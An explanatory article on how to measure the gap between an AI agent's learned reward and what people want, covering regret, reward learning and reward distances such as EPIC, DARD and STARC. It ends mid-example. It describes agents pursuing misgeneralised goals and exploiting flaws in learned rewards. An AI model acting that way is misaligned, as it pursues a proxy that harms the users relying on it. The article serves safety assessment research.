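# Measuring the gap between what an AI agent has learned and what people expect, and deciding from it when the agent is safe to operate

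## What is being compared when an agent is called misaligned?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a robot that carries parcels, a car that drives itself, or a software assistant that works through a task with access to someone's files. People call an agent misaligned when its goals or its actions depart from what they want, and these are two different comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the word to a model whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, which compares one goal with another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead describes the aim as a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions, which compares behaviour with a goal. An agent can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, so a figure for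 "misalignment" means little unless the reader knows which two things it compares.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) define them roughly as follows.

A state, $s \in S$, describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, what it carries and which floors are wet. An action, $a \in A$, is something the agent can do in that state. A reward function, $R(s,a) \in \mathbb{R}$, assigns a number to each state and action, where higher is better. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

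The expected return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones:

$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Regret is the gap between the best return that any policy could achieve and the return of the policy in question. Here $R^*$ stands for the true objective, meaning what the people concerned want from the agent, whether or not anyone can write it down:

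$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_{R^*}(\pi') - V_{R^*}(\pi)$$

An agent has to be scored by the true objective, because any agent that plans well has zero regret under the reward function it has learned, however bad that function is.

### One robot, three routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with three routes to the same door. The person who uses it assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and 5 to each wet patch. The robot has learned the right penalty for a minute but a penalty of only 0.5 for a wet patch.

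| Route | Minutes | Wet patches | Cost to the person | Cost under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 17 | 12.5 |

The robot takes A because A scores best under its learned reward. For the person, A has a penalty of 9 and the best route has a penalty of 6, so the regret is 3. To the person, a regret of 3 is as bad as a dry delivery that arrives three minutes late.

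The regret of 3 depends on the unit, and would be 180 if the person had counted in seconds. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard thresholds in raw reward units as uninterpretable for this reason, and divide regret by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random. A random choice among the three routes has an average cost of 10.67, which is 4.67 worse than B, so the robot's normalised regret is 0.64. Dividing instead by the gap between the best and worst routes, which is 11, gives 0.27. Since the same mistake can give either figure, a normalised regret needs to be reported with the range it was divided by.

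### Where a learned objective comes from

A wrong weight can be a typing error in a hand-written reward. It can also come from learning the reward from people, in which case the error is harder to see.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrated behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot only copies an expert's turns, it has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. If it infers that fast roads with few stop signs score well, it can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. A common approach writes the reward as a weighted sum of features such as road speed and number of stop signs, then alternates between adjusting the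 weights to explain the demonstrations better and recomputing the best policy under the new weights.

Suppose the person demonstrates route B to the delivery robot. Let $m$ be the penalty for a minute and $p$ the penalty for a wet patch. Route B is the best choice if $6m \le 4m + p$ and $6m \le 12m + p$. For anyone who dislikes delay, both conditions hold whenever a wet patch is at least as bad as two minutes of delay. The true value of 5 minutes per patch fits the demonstration, but so do 2, 3 and 500. Setting both penalties to zero fits too, because every route is then equally good. Even a person who enjoys long trips ($m = -1$) would choose B if $p \ge 6$.

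The other common source is preferences. The learner shows a person two stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, and records which one the person prefers. Most methods then use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the canonical basis for a reward model. Each option has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks it is its share of the two strengths combined. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) states the version for trajectories, in which $G(\tau)$ is the total predicted reward along trajectory $\tau$:

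$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{G(\tau_1)}}{e^{G(\tau_1)} + e^{G(\tau_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

How much the learner can infer about the weight on a wet patch depends heavily on which routes the person is asked to compare. Routes A and C each have one wet patch, so the patches cancel, and the model predicts a choice of A more than 99.9% of the time whether the weight is 5, 0.5 or 0. Between B and C, the model predicts B 99.998% of the time with a weight of 5 and 99.85% with a weight of 0.5, a difference that would take many hundreds of answers to detect. Only the choice between A and B can distinguish the two weights with a few answers, because the model predicts B 95% of the time with a weight of 5 and 18% with a weight of 0.5. A robot that never received an answer to that question could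 easily end up with a weight of 0.5.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three sources of this ambiguity: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that really do differ. More data of the same kind does not necessarily reduce the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data even when the supply is unlimited. They also showed that the ambiguity does no harm if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also produce the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy.

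The delivery robot shows how the condition can fail. A robot that learned a penalty of 3 per wet patch from the demonstration of B takes B, as the person would. Suppose it then moves to a building with a 3-minute route past one wet patch and a 7-minute dry route. Under its learned reward, the wet route has a total penalty of 6 and the dry one 7, so it takes the wet route, which has a penalty of 8 under the person's reward. Its regret was 0 in the old building and is 1 in the new one, although the demonstration was perfect and the learner made no error in using it.

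An agent can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a small grid world where the reward was +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. Shields gave no reward but protected the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so it made sense to collect shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. Nobody wrote or fitted a wrong reward here, and the learned objective can be seen only in the agent's behaviour.

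Situations that distinguish a proxy reward from the true objective may be rare in training, which suggests deliberately searching for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports experiments in which an adversary picks training levels where the agent's regret is high. In one environment, every method of this type still produced agents that pursued the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from the proxy. This is encouraging, but these methods require an estimate of regret during training, and therefore a true reward to score against.

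### Four things that can come apart

In the delivery example, the true objective is 5 per wet patch, the learned objective is 0.5 per wet patch, and the behaviour is route A. The fourth item is the expectation, which is what a person believes the robot will do. Each can be wrong while others are right.

The robot with a weight of 3 has the wrong objective but behaves correctly in the first building, so the distance between its reward function and the correct one is above zero while its regret is zero. If a robot has the correct weight of 5 but its camera misses the wet patch, it takes A, which looks like a dry four-minute route. Its regret is then above zero, although its reward function is correct. Leike and colleagues say one advantage of learning the reward separately from the policy is that people can then check the alignment of each.

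A robot may also have no way to represent what the person cares about. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that people give demonstrations and corrections in terms of the features that matter to them, while the robot interprets them in terms of its own. If the delivery robot's features don't include wet floors, it can't learn a sensible weight for them from any number of demonstrations. It may instead attribute the person's detours to a feature it does record, such as the width of the corridor.

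People's expectations can differ from all the rest. For example, the robot may take B, as its user wants, while a colleague who thinks the floor is dry expects A and reports a fault.

### Misaligned, incompetent or broken

Regret measures how badly an agent did, but not why. A robot that picks one of the three routes at random has an average regret of 4.67, which is worse than the 3 of the robot that always takes A. But the random robot is merely incompetent and has no wrong objective to correct.

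Shah and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of failure in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could see them. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made its result worse.

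They call the second failure goal misgeneralisation and define it by two conditions. In the new setting, the agent must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, which they test provisionally by asking whether a little further tuning would make it perform well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to have desires. This makes it useful for measurement, since an assessor can often observe an agent's behaviour but can seldom inspect its goals.

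The distinction matters for the remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, argues that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a better model of the world, though normally an improvement, can do harm when the reward is biased, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot with a weight of 0.5 would find more wet shortcuts if it had a more detailed map.

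In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in agents built on large language models. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into bias, the part that recurs in the same direction, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance, a pattern closer to the random robot's than the steady one's. The result is limited because the models date from 2025 or earlier and, more importantly, because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers saw no meaningful fault in the training objective. Where that objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve.

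There is less agreement on where malfunction ends and misalignment begins. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) say that researchers use "value misalignment" inconsistently, and they propose definitions for actions that human ethical norms don't allow. Such an action is misuse if someone supplied malicious input or tampered with the agent. If the situation was harmless, the action is malfunction when the agent was unreliable and misalignment when it was working reliably. The scheme is simple, but it counts an agent as malfunctioning when the agent stays competent and pursues an unintended objective in new surroundings.

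In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is a malfunction under Chen and colleagues' scheme and a wrong goal under Shah and colleagues' definition. The second reading seems more useful for deciding what to repair, because the agent navigated well and improving its navigation would not have led it to the coin.

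### From a measurement to a decision

People deciding whether a system should be allowed to run in a given place usually rely on its task performance score. Saisubramanian (2024) raised three concerns about this evidence in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*.

Aggregate measures of performance can miss side effects. Saisubramanian's example is a household robot that scores well for cleaning the floor while spraying water on the power sockets. The delivery robot would also do well on such a measure, because it arrives in 4 minutes and the person's preferred route takes 6.

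Another concerns agents that learn from human feedback, which may acquire a proxy reward that merely correlates with the training data. The methods of the time offered no way to verify during learning which reward an agent had acquired. The error might surface only after deployment, when it would be hard to tell whether the learning or the planning was at fault. A 2023 algorithm that Saisubramanian developed with Mahmud and Zilberstein partly addresses this problem. It generates explanations of the current reward model, a human tester judges them, and the algorithm narrows its range of candidate rewards accordingly. In the delivery case, a tester who learned that the robot counts a wet patch as half a minute could reject that weight before the robot delivered its first parcel.

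Unsafe behaviour can still go unnoticed when the aggregate figures cover both the policy and the learned reward. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips, and every floor is dry on 95 of them. It then picks the right route 95% of the time, and its average regret is 0.15. Both figures look excellent, but all of the harm occurs on the five trips past a wet patch.

Deciding whether an agent is safe to operate also depends on things that measuring the agent cannot provide. Trinh and colleagues, for instance, let a robot declare that it has had enough teaching once the probability that its regret stays below $\varepsilon$ reaches $\alpha$, but somebody has to choose both numbers. Leike and colleagues accept that complete trust is out of reach, and note that how much can go wrong depends partly on the scope of the task, since an agent that selects music has fewer ways to do damage than one that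 cleans a room.

Regret depends on the place as well as the task. In a hospital where a wet patch costs the people there 50, route A costs 54 and route B costs 6. The delivery robot's regret rises from 3 to 48, although the robot, its learned reward and its route are unchanged. Approval would therefore have to name the operating conditions it covers, meaning the places, tasks and users. These regrets are exact only because the example gives the true cost of a wet patch. The assessor of a real robot may have its learned weights but has to estimate the people's weights.

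## How can the distance between two reward functions be computed?

The simplest way to compare a learned reward with the true one is to subtract the weights, but the result can be very misleading. The delivery robot's user assigns a penalty of 5 to a wet patch. A learned penalty of 8 is off by 3 and a learned penalty of 1.9 is off by 3.1, so the errors are nearly equal. But with a penalty of 8, the total penalty is 12 for route A and 6 for route B, so the robot takes B, as the user would. With 1.9, the totals are 5.9 for A and 6 for B, so the robot takes A and has a regret of 3.

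Subtraction also picks up differences that don't matter. A robot that has learned weights of 10 per minute and 50 per wet patch is far from the person's 1 and 5, yet it makes the same choices as the person in every building. Subtraction can miss important differences too. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and its exact negative can be arbitrarily close if both consist of tiny numbers, although the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other.

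### Comparing weights, or comparing results

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures researchers use when robots learn from people. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones. A common one is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions. Reward-based measures, such as regret, let the robot plan with the learned weights and score its path with the true ones.

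The paper's example is a robot that drives along smooth curves and trades path length against jerkiness. The user weighs the two equally, at 0.5 each. One robot has learned weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another has learned 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98, so alignment does not distinguish them. On the way to one goal, the 0.4/0.6 robot has a regret of 0.08 and the 0.6/0.4 robot has 0.52. When the goal moves, their regrets are 0.17 and 0, so the robot with the lower regret at the original goal is the worse one for the new goal.

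Alignment also depends on units. The delivery robot with a wet-patch penalty of 1.9 has an alignment of 0.96 with its user when time is measured in minutes. Measuring time in seconds raises the alignment above 0.9999, but the robot still takes the wrong route.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested 1,000 combinations of user and task in each of three simulations (navigation near people, driving, and a robot arm serving drinks). The linear correlation between alignment and the reward collected averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, and was negative for some combinations. Reward in one task instance predicted reward in another rather weakly for navigation and driving (0.44 and 0.48) and much better for the arm (0.80). They also proved that a robot can lose an unlimited amount of reward even when alignment is just short of 1. These results show that both families can fail, but not how often they fail in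 practice, because the weights were drawn at random and the planning problems were fairly simple.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call the rollout method. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may come from the training algorithm instead of the reward. A good score can also mislead, because the learned reward may fail in a different environment. The delivery robot with a wet-patch penalty of 3, for instance, had no regret in its first building but went wrong in the next. Testing the learned reward on held-out data has a related weakness, since optimising the reward takes the agent to situations that the data did not cover.

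These problems are a reason to compute the distance directly from the two reward functions, without training anything. The distance should be zero when the differences between the functions have no consequences.

### Differences that have no consequences

"No consequences" can reasonably be defined in more than one way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures from weak ones, which require only the best action to match, to strong ones, which require the whole structure of the reward to match. A distance in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. The most thoroughly studied distances are stricter and treat two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters because training often stops short of the optimum, and people then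 need to know whether a policy that looks better under the learned reward really is better.

From here on, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can also depend on the next state, and the triple $(s,a,s')$ is called a transition. Three kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as with the robot that has learned 10 and 50.

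Potential shaping attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose routes A and B each have two legs, and the wet patch is on the first leg of route A. Let the potential be 0 at the depot, 10 in the wet corridor on route A, 1 in the lobby on route B, and 4 at the door. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

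| Leg | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: depot to wet corridor | −7 | +10 | 3 |
| A: wet corridor to door | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| B: depot to lobby | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| B: lobby to door | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The shaped reward for each leg is very different from the original, and the first leg of A now looks like the best move on the map. But each route's total rises by the same 4, because the potentials of the places in between cancel. A goes from −9 to −5 and B from −6 to −2, so B is still better by 3.

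The last kind of change redistributes reward among the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a wet floor half the time and a dry floor half the time. The average reward is −5 whether the rewards are −10 for wet and 0 for dry, −5 for both, or 0 for wet and −10 for dry. A policy's average total reward is therefore the same under all three. But this holds only while the odds are even. If the floor becomes wet nine times out of ten, the averages are −9, −5 and −1. Unlike scaling and shaping, which are harmless in any environment, redistribution is harmless only for particular transition probabilities. Rewards for impossible transitions, such as jumping through a wall, can take any value without affecting behaviour.

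Skalse and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that, in a given environment, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes shaping and scaling before it compares anything. It begins by putting each reward in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation:

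$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and next state are both random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. Raising the potential of $s$ by 10 lowers both the reward for the transition and the average reward for leaving $s$ by 10, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels changes to the potential of $s'$ in the same way, and the $\bar{m}$ term removes constant shifts.

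The next step takes a sample of transitions and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and −1 if they move oppositely. EPIC turns this into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The result runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated rewards, with a correlation of 0, are 0.71 apart.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. Rewards learned by two simple methods had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Rewards from two versions of a more elaborate method had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on those scored −27 and −31. The gap between the good and bad rewards persisted when the researchers moved the wall.

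Mirage, a reward designed to defeat the method, matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, which never goes near that spot. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30. Any distance computed from samples can miss differences in places the samples don't cover, so the choice of sample, known as the coverage distribution, is as important as the formula.

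### DARD

Because EPIC pairs up states at random, many of the transitions in its averages cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training data contains no such transitions, so a learned reward's values on them are more or less arbitrary. They built a reward that was equivalent to the true one on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.64, about the same as for an unrelated reward, although a policy trained on the constructed reward did very well.

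Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of how the environment responds to actions and averages over nearby transitions instead:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\, m_T(s') - \gamma\, q(s,s')$$

Now $m_T(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $x$, when the model predicts the next state. The last term, $q(s,s')$, is the average reward for moving from a state that can follow $s$ to a state that can follow $s'$. The final step is the same Pearson distance. In a simulated robot arm task, a reward learned by regression led to a return of 82 and one learned from preferences led to 33. EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

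DARD needs a model of the environment, and it is reliable only if the environment stays much the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, as happens when a robot moves in very small time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that impossible transitions can affect the DARD distance because the term $q(s,s')$ includes moves between states that may not be able to follow one another. In their example, the environment cycles through three states whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions in this environment still have a DARD distance above zero. DARD also lacks a proof that a small distance limits regret.

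### STARC

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, which they compute in three steps: canonicalise, normalise, measure.

Canonicalisation now has to remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Take any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return it collects on average from state $s$. Then

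$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. The result is how much better or worse action $a$ is than simply carrying on with $\pi$. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping.

Normalisation divides the canonical reward by its size, $n(c(R))$, which removes differences in scale. The size can be any norm, a mathematical measure of length such as the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, using a norm or a function that behaves like one.

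The delivery robot has only one choice to make, so the calculation is short. Under the person's reward, the routes score −9, −6 and −17, and a random choice averages −10.67. Subtracting this average gives 1.67, 4.67 and −6.33. Dividing by the $L_2$ length of that list, 8.04, gives 0.21, 0.58 and −0.79. For the robot with a penalty of 1.9, the same steps give 0.42, 0.40 and −0.82. The $L_2$ distance between the two lists is 0.28.

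| Learned penalty per wet patch | Error in the weight | Regret of the route taken | Worst-case regret (share of the range) | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 2.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Worst-case regret covers every possible pair of policies, including policies that choose a route at random. For example, a robot with a penalty of 2.1 assigns a cost of 6.1 to route A and the same cost to a gamble that leads to B 98.8% of the time and to C the rest of the time. The person assigns a cost of 9 to A and 6.14 to the gamble. The robot is indifferent between them, so it could pick A and lose 2.86, which is 0.26 of the 11-point range between the person's best and worst routes.

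The distance tracks worst-case regret closely, much better than the error in the weight does. It does not track the regret of the route taken, which jumps from 0 to 3 when the penalty drops from 2.1 to 1.9, while the distance hardly changes.

### Soundness and completeness

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss. Suppose the learned reward $\hat{R}$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Soundness requires a constant $U$, the same for all pairs of rewards, such that

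$$V_{R^*}(\pi_1) - V_{R^*}(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi V_{R^*}(\pi) - \min_\pi V_{R^*}(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R^*, \hat{R})$$

The left side is what people lose if the agent moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the inequality bounds normalised regret, meaning regret divided by that gap.

A distance is complete if a large value means the learned reward would cause a large loss on some pair of policies. If a distance isn't complete, it can be large even for a harmless reward. It also needs to be sound, because otherwise a dangerous reward can have a small distance.

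Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and they explain the result geometrically. Each policy makes each transition with a certain frequency, and its return is the sum of those frequencies times the rewards. The policies can therefore be treated as points that form a solid shape in a space with many dimensions, and a reward function as a direction in that space. Canonicalising and normalising a reward function leave only its direction within the shape. If two reward functions have nearly the same direction, moving along one also increases the return under the other. The worst-case loss grows with the angle between the two directions, and every STARC distance agrees with that angle up to constant factors. Any other sound and complete distance does too, which leaves little room for a fundamentally better one of this type.

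EPIC does have a regret bound. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of the policy that is optimal under the other reward is at most

$$16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1} D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $K$ reflects how well the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. The trouble is $\lVert R\rVert_2$, the overall size of the numbers in the reward, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies are close together. If the delivery robot's reward included a penalty of a million for passing through walls, the limit on its regret would rise accordingly, although the most it can lose is 11.

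Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that EPIC is not sound. They start with a reward and its exact negative, so the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other. They shrink both, then add to each the same large component that only redistributes reward over next states. This does not change behaviour, but the shared component now dominates the correlation. If it is ten times the size of the part that affects behaviour, the EPIC distance is only about 0.1, and making it larger brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero.

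EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose opening a certain door is the only action that gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the door leads to the hall and 0.1 if it leads to the stairs, and another swaps these values. Under both, a policy scores higher the more often it opens the door, so they order policies identically, yet EPIC assigns them a nonzero distance.

### Do the proofs make a difference in practice?

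Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They tried 223 measures, most of them combinations of a canonicalisation, a normalisation and a distance, and checked how closely each one followed regret.

| Measure ($L_2$ norm throughout) | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
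| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, which is strong evidence that removing redistribution helps. However, the choice of norm mattered about as much as the canonicalisation. DARD's correlation reached 0.861 with other norms, slightly above the 0.856 in the table, while one choice lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a simpler version of VAL that does not remove redistribution and so lacks the guarantees. The environments were generated at random and may differ from real tasks in ways that favour one measure or another.

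### Can an assessor set an absolute threshold?

In the experiments above, the distances rank rewards well. That does not make them reliable for deciding whether to release a robot by a fixed threshold, such as "accept any learned reward within 0.2 of the true one". A test in the simulated arm environment Reacher shows why.

Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to four other rewards. The first was a copy that differed only by potential shaping. Its true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact negative of the true reward. The estimates are in the right order, but any threshold below 0.9 would reject the shaped copy, which is equivalent to the true reward.

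They attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. This doesn't explain why the estimate for the exact negative is below its true distance of 2. Noise that affects the two rewards separately seems to fit the results better, because it would weaken any relation between them and push every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. The useful range between equivalent and unrelated rewards would then have shrunk from 1.41 to about 0.5.

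An assessor could partly correct for this by measuring the distance to a shaped copy of the true reward in the same environment and treating the result as zero. The assessor also needs to state which scale the distance uses. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1 and puts unrelated rewards near 0.5, where almost all pairs of rewards lie. Half the $L_2$ distance between two unrelated normalized rewards is 0.71. A reported distance of 0.5 could therefore mean that the rewards are unrelated or that they are considerably more similar, depending on the scale.

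The distance also depends on the transitions used to compute it. In Wulfe and colleagues' arm task, the DARD distance of the regression reward was 0.050 on transitions from a random policy and 0.184 on transitions from an expert, although the rewards were the same.

The theoretical bounds on regret have large constants, which makes it hard to get a threshold from them. The proof of soundness gives a simple bound for one STARC metric, which normalises by the gap between the best and worst returns and then takes the largest difference on any single transition. If the distance under that metric is $d$, normalised regret is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is $200d$, so a guarantee of at most 10% regret requires a distance of 0.0005 or less. That distance is less extreme than it looks, because the normalisation may shrink individual rewards to around a hundredth.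 EPIC's bound is far looser. On a grid with 100 states and 4 actions and a uniform sample, $K$ can be as high as 40,000, and the factor in front of the reward's size is then 64 million.

### When data are sparse

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the problem that an assessor usually sees few transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In an eight-state simulation where the correct canonical value was 0, EPIC's estimates had a standard deviation of 0 when the sample included every transition, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when about three quarters were missing.

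The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data and adds four terms so that the potentials still cancel. It provides an upper bound on regret, and it outperformed EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, in tests ranging from grids to the video game StarCraft II and hospital data. The theory behind its robustness assumes that the sample is missing very few of the transitions that can occur.

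Nyanhongo and colleagues chose not to build on STARC because VAL needs a value function, and computing one can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues think VAL takes little compute, since it requires evaluating only one fixed policy. The computation is probably manageable in many settings, but the Reacher estimates raise doubts about accuracy.

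### The true reward has to be known

All of these distances compare a learned reward with the true one, so they can be computed only when the true reward is known. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

When the true reward exists but is expensive to consult, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in $R_P$ to a limited number of queries and comparing learned rewards with $R_P$. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from $R_P$ plus the distance between $R_P$ and the true reward. The assessor still needs an upper limit on that second distance, which can come only from consulting the true reward.

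When there is no true reward to compare against, one proposal is to compute the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data, and look for clusters. A reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right than one that only a single method produces. This seems reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes. But if nobody asked the delivery robot's user to choose between A and B, several models trained on the user's answers could easily agree on a wrong wet-patch penalty of 0.5.

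## Does a small error in a learned reward guarantee good behaviour?

Developers can rarely compute the distance between a learned reward and the true one, so they usually check how well the learned reward predicts examples kept out of its training. A small error on these examples is reassuring, but an agent trained on the reward learns to do whatever scores well, including anything the reward model overrates.

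A reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that the main cause is distributional shift, meaning that the optimised policy meets a different mix of situations from the one in the data.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes, which appear equally often in the data. The person assigns a cost of 6 to 999 of them and a cost of 16 to the last, which runs through a laboratory. The learned reward gives the correct cost for the 999 routes but a cost slightly below 6 for the laboratory route. It is wrong by about 10 on 0.1% of the data, so its average error is about 0.01. The robot takes the laboratory route every time because it has the lowest learned cost, and its regret is 10. A robot that picked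 routes at random would have an average regret of 0.01.

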